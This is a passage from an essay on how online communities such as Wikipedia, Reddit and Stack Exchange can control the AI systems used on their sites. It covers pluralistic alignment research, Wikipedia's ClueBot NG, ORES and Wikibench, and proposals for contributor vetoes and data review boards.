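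Sorensen and colleagues also compared several models before and after preference training, and found that the trained versions' answers to survey questions generally matched the spread of human answers less well. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it fits the way preference training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answers. None of the three aims concerns whether a community should have the model. A steerable model could follow an instruction not to write articles, but whoever runs it could change that instruction.

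In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions such as voting, to AI alignment. They report no experiment, but argue that developers already make collective decisions when they pool feedback, and should choose openly who gives it, in what form, and how to combine it.

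One property it discusses is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option should not change the result. The Borda count lacks this property. In the invented vote, suppose the host adds a second automatic option that differs only in its font, and everyone ranks it just below the first. With four options, a first place is worth three points, and automatic summaries now beat reviewed ones by 2,200 points to 1,700. An AI developer can produce hundreds of near-copies in a few seconds, so this weakness matters in practice. Social choice theory can handle refusal easily, because a voting rule works just as well with "none" on the ballot, but the host still decides whether to include it.

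Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write an AI model's rules in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI system uses to judge which of two outputs is better. The system makes some of the comparisons that people would otherwise make. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online discussion tool, to propose 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

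They then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as disability and age. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train a model on rules the public wrote without making it less useful. However, it left out statements that divided the participants, which are the ones a community would most need to settle. Anthropic had also already decided to build a chatbot before it asked people how the chatbot should behave.

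More recently, *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2025) used votes on Reddit comments to learn what different subreddits consider a good answer. Telling the model which subreddit it was writing for improved its answers considerably, while naming a random one made them worse. So communities differ in ways a model can learn. But the method can also learn the preferences of a subreddit that bans AI, because the votes are on members' own comments and do not record the ban. Moderators will find the model's answers harder to recognise as the method improves.

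*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers and others, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. People can't reveal that they want something different if every candidate answer is similar, so the researchers generated more varied candidates before collecting almost 200,000 comparisons. The invented vote has the same kind of problem, because the options offered limit what anyone can learn from the choices. The researchers' solution adds different answers, but not the option of having no AI.

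These researchers study how to train a model, and whether to use it is a separate decision. But a host that has trained a model on a community's preferences can easily present the model as something the community wanted.

### AI that Wikipedia's editors accepted

English Wikipedia's editors have let an AI program, ClueBot NG, edit articles since 2010. It estimates how likely each edit is to be vandalism and undoes the most likely cases without waiting for a person. According to its user page, *User:ClueBot NG*, it catches about 40% of vandalism when set to misjudge no more than 0.1% of good edits. An older setting allowed 0.25% and caught about 55%.

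English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day, according to *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020). If the program checked all of them, it could undo about 350 good edits a day at the old setting and about 140 at the stricter one, although further filters reduce both numbers. The stricter setting also leaves more vandalism for volunteers to remove themselves.

Like other Wikipedia bots, ClueBot NG first had to pass trials. In the Wikipedia discussion *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), someone asked why it had flagged an edit as possible vandalism, and a developer explained that it had probably misread colour codes. Another person had received a harsh warning, did not realise they could reverse the bot's decision, and worried that trying again would make it treat them as more of a vandal. An accuracy figure would not have shown that the warning was harsh or that this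 person was confused.

Wikipedia's bot policy strictly limits the judgements that programs can make without supervision. It normally forbids them even to correct spelling, because they cannot account for every case in which an odd spelling is right. One program, ClueBot NG, may remove vandalism because editors have agreed to the task and accepted a certain rate of mistakes. Administrators can switch it off by editing a page that it checks.

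ORES, a service the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2015, works differently because it only scores edits. It estimates the chance that an edit is damaging or was made in bad faith, and volunteers decide what to do with the estimate. By 2020 it had 110 models covering 44 languages. Its developers estimated that without such help, people would need 483 hours a day to review edits across all the language editions, and that ORES could cut this by 90%.

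Whether a score is reliable enough depends on how it is used. Halfaker and Geiger describe a setting that lets volunteers skip 88% of edits and still catch 75% of the damaging ones. Only about a fifth of the edits it flags are damaging, which is fine if a person looks at each one but terrible if a program undoes them all.

Something like this happened on Spanish Wikipedia, where a volunteer built PatruBOT to undo edits with high ORES scores but set the threshold too low. Confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES had rated their edits as bad. Other editors listed PatruBOT's mistakes on public pages, agreed that it should stop, and had an administrator block it. They did not need the Foundation's help or machine learning expertise. In 2018 another program, SeroBOT, took over the job with a higher threshold.

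Volunteers also changed the models. Italian editors sorted ORES's mistakes by type and noticed that it treated "ha", the Italian for "has", as laughter. A Basque editor thought a model for judging article quality gave too much weight to category links. When the team removed the links from the model, it did slightly worse on formal tests, but editors said its ratings matched their idea of quality better.

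Dutch editors at first opposed any quality model. They doubted that a program could measure what they cared about, and they did not want standards from the English edition. They approved a trial after learning that they could train the model on their own ratings and that only people who opted in would see its scores. Halfaker and Geiger helped develop or observed the system and picked these cases, so the cases may not be typical. Still, the Dutch editors moved from refusal to limited acceptance once the terms changed.

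### Letting editors write the test

Whoever chooses the test for AI systems often decides which system looks best. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) let editors build a test for programs that detect damaging edits. Over about a week, 12 editors labelled 757 edits. Each editor gave a personal judgement, and the group also discussed edits to settle on a shared label, which did not have to match the majority's view. The dataset keeps both kinds of label and records how confident people were, so a developer can tell a hard case from a real disagreement. For example, editors confidently disagreed about an edit that broke a style guideline but arguably made the text easier to read.

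The researchers used the test to compare ORES with Revert-Risk, the model the Foundation had built to replace it. Given a random damaging edit and a random harmless one, ORES would score the damaging edit higher 84% of the time, and Revert-Risk 79%. The Foundation's evaluation had favoured Revert-Risk, but it used records of which edits people had undone, and people undo edits for many reasons. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an editor's repairs. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the repair would be undone, but therefore wrongly rated it as damaging.

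The labels are useful, but the comparison is less conclusive. ORES had an advantage in the test because it was trained on editors' answers to nearly the same question, and 12 editors cannot represent a whole community. To check the new labels, the researchers took 33 edits on which these differed from older labels made by editors working alone. Five other editors discussed the edits without seeing either set of labels, and they agreed more often with the new ones.

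The editors also settled matters that the researchers had not asked them to. They rewrote the definition of a damaging edit, removed edits that only administrators could see, and added a statement that nobody should use the data elsewhere on Wikipedia without a strong consensus. With that statement, they refused some uses of their own work in advance. One editor whom the researchers had interviewed while designing the system wanted shared tests to help people decide "whether we want this or not in our community". Such a test can inform that decision, but somebody still has to give editors the power to make it. *PolicyCraft* (2025), a later system by some of the same researchers, comes closer to giving a group that power, because it helps members write their own rules by discussing and voting on concrete cases. Students on two university courses reached more agreement with it than with a version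 that did not guide them through cases. But a course policy binds only the people on the course, and a community would also need its host to follow the rules it wrote.

### Why these tools were acceptable

ClueBot NG and ORES had limited jobs that volunteers understood. Editors could inspect the mistakes, change how the tools were used, and stop a program without the host's permission. The AI summaries of 2025 had almost none of these features, and the Foundation kept control over turning them on or off.

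A simpler explanation is that editors like AI when it saves them work. Removing vandalism is tedious, and a mistake takes one click to undo, whereas checking a machine-written article can take hours. This explains a lot, but not why editors stopped PatruBOT, which did the same popular job as its successor but made too many mistakes. It also doesn't explain why the Dutch editors changed their minds about a single tool when they learned that they could control it. Editors probably wanted such tools because they saved work, and accepted particular ones because they could control them.

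Their acceptance did not protect everybody, since a community that controls an AI system can still use it against people who have no say. According to research cited by Halfaker and Geiger, fast, automated quality control, with its standard warning messages, made Wikipedia dismissive towards newcomers and so caused a steady decline in the number of editors. An early version of ORES also rated nearly every edit by an unregistered or new user as damaging. The team fixed this after complaints, but the problem could have lasted because the people who approved and ran these tools were experienced editors, who benefited from less vandalism and rarely received the warnings.

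The Foundation could have applied the same procedure to its summaries, first asking editors whether they would allow a trial. If they agreed, some of them could have labelled a few hundred summaries as supported or unsupported by the article and set a maximum error rate. The Foundation could then have run a small trial, which administrators could switch off, and asked readers what they thought. Preference training would have come after that, to make the summaries clearer for the readers who wanted them.

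### Making the host listen

Wikipedia's editors could use these controls because the Foundation leaves most decisions about bots to them. Contributors on company-owned sites would need the company to give up some power. Wu and colleagues propose giving contributors a veto on the company's board and a separate review board for data shared with AI companies.

The veto is the simpler proposal, but it protects whatever already exists, including bad rules. Company directors generally owe their duty to the company, so an elected representative might have to choose between that legal duty and the people who elected them. A contract that lets contributors reject certain policies directly would avoid this conflict. The moderators' vote on violations in the 2023 strike settlement is a limited version of this.

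A data review board could not stop AI developers from using Stack Exchange's posts in ways their open licence allows. It could control only what the company adds, such as a fast, continuous feed. That could still be valuable, because developers pay for such feeds. The board could insist on credit for authors, publish who was buying the data, or require the company to spend some of the income on moderation tools, all of which Wu and colleagues mention as things a community may want. A similar board could have much more influence on Reddit, where users have not granted everyone an open licence.

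Aligning a system with a community need not take much money. Wikibench offered each of its 12 editors $150, so its 757 labelled edits cost at most about $1,800, or $2.40 each. Some models need tens of thousands of training examples, and at that price 20,000 would cost about $48,000, a small expense for a company that sells data for millions. Volunteers' time is harder to secure, especially if they have to read contracts and technical reports. A host that gains from the arrangement should pay for it, though a board that depends on the company's money may find it harder to say no.

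Insiders may also take over. During the strike, a small group of moderators and very active users did most of the planning, and they would probably fill any new seats. In the invented vote, a representative of the active editors would veto even the reviewed summaries, which three quarters of editors and all the readers preferred to no summaries. Random selection could fill some of the seats with occasional contributors and readers. They would need time and help to learn the subject, but they are the most likely to ask why a newcomer gets such a harsh warning.

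Delay does more harm in some decisions than others. When ChatGPT answers flooded Stack Overflow, moderators had to act within days, and a board that met monthly would have been too slow. Moderators could be allowed to impose emergency rules that expire unless the community confirms them. A sale of data deserves more caution, because a month's delay may cost the company some income, but contributors cannot take back their answers if the board approves a bad deal.

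Some improvements do not need a board. Wu and colleagues recommend letting moderators set their own rules on AI-generated content and showing those rules where people write their posts, which should help newcomers comply. They also advise communities to back up their data regularly and maintain an active meeting place that the host does not control. Both take work even when nothing seems wrong, and the people most able to do it are usually busy moderating.
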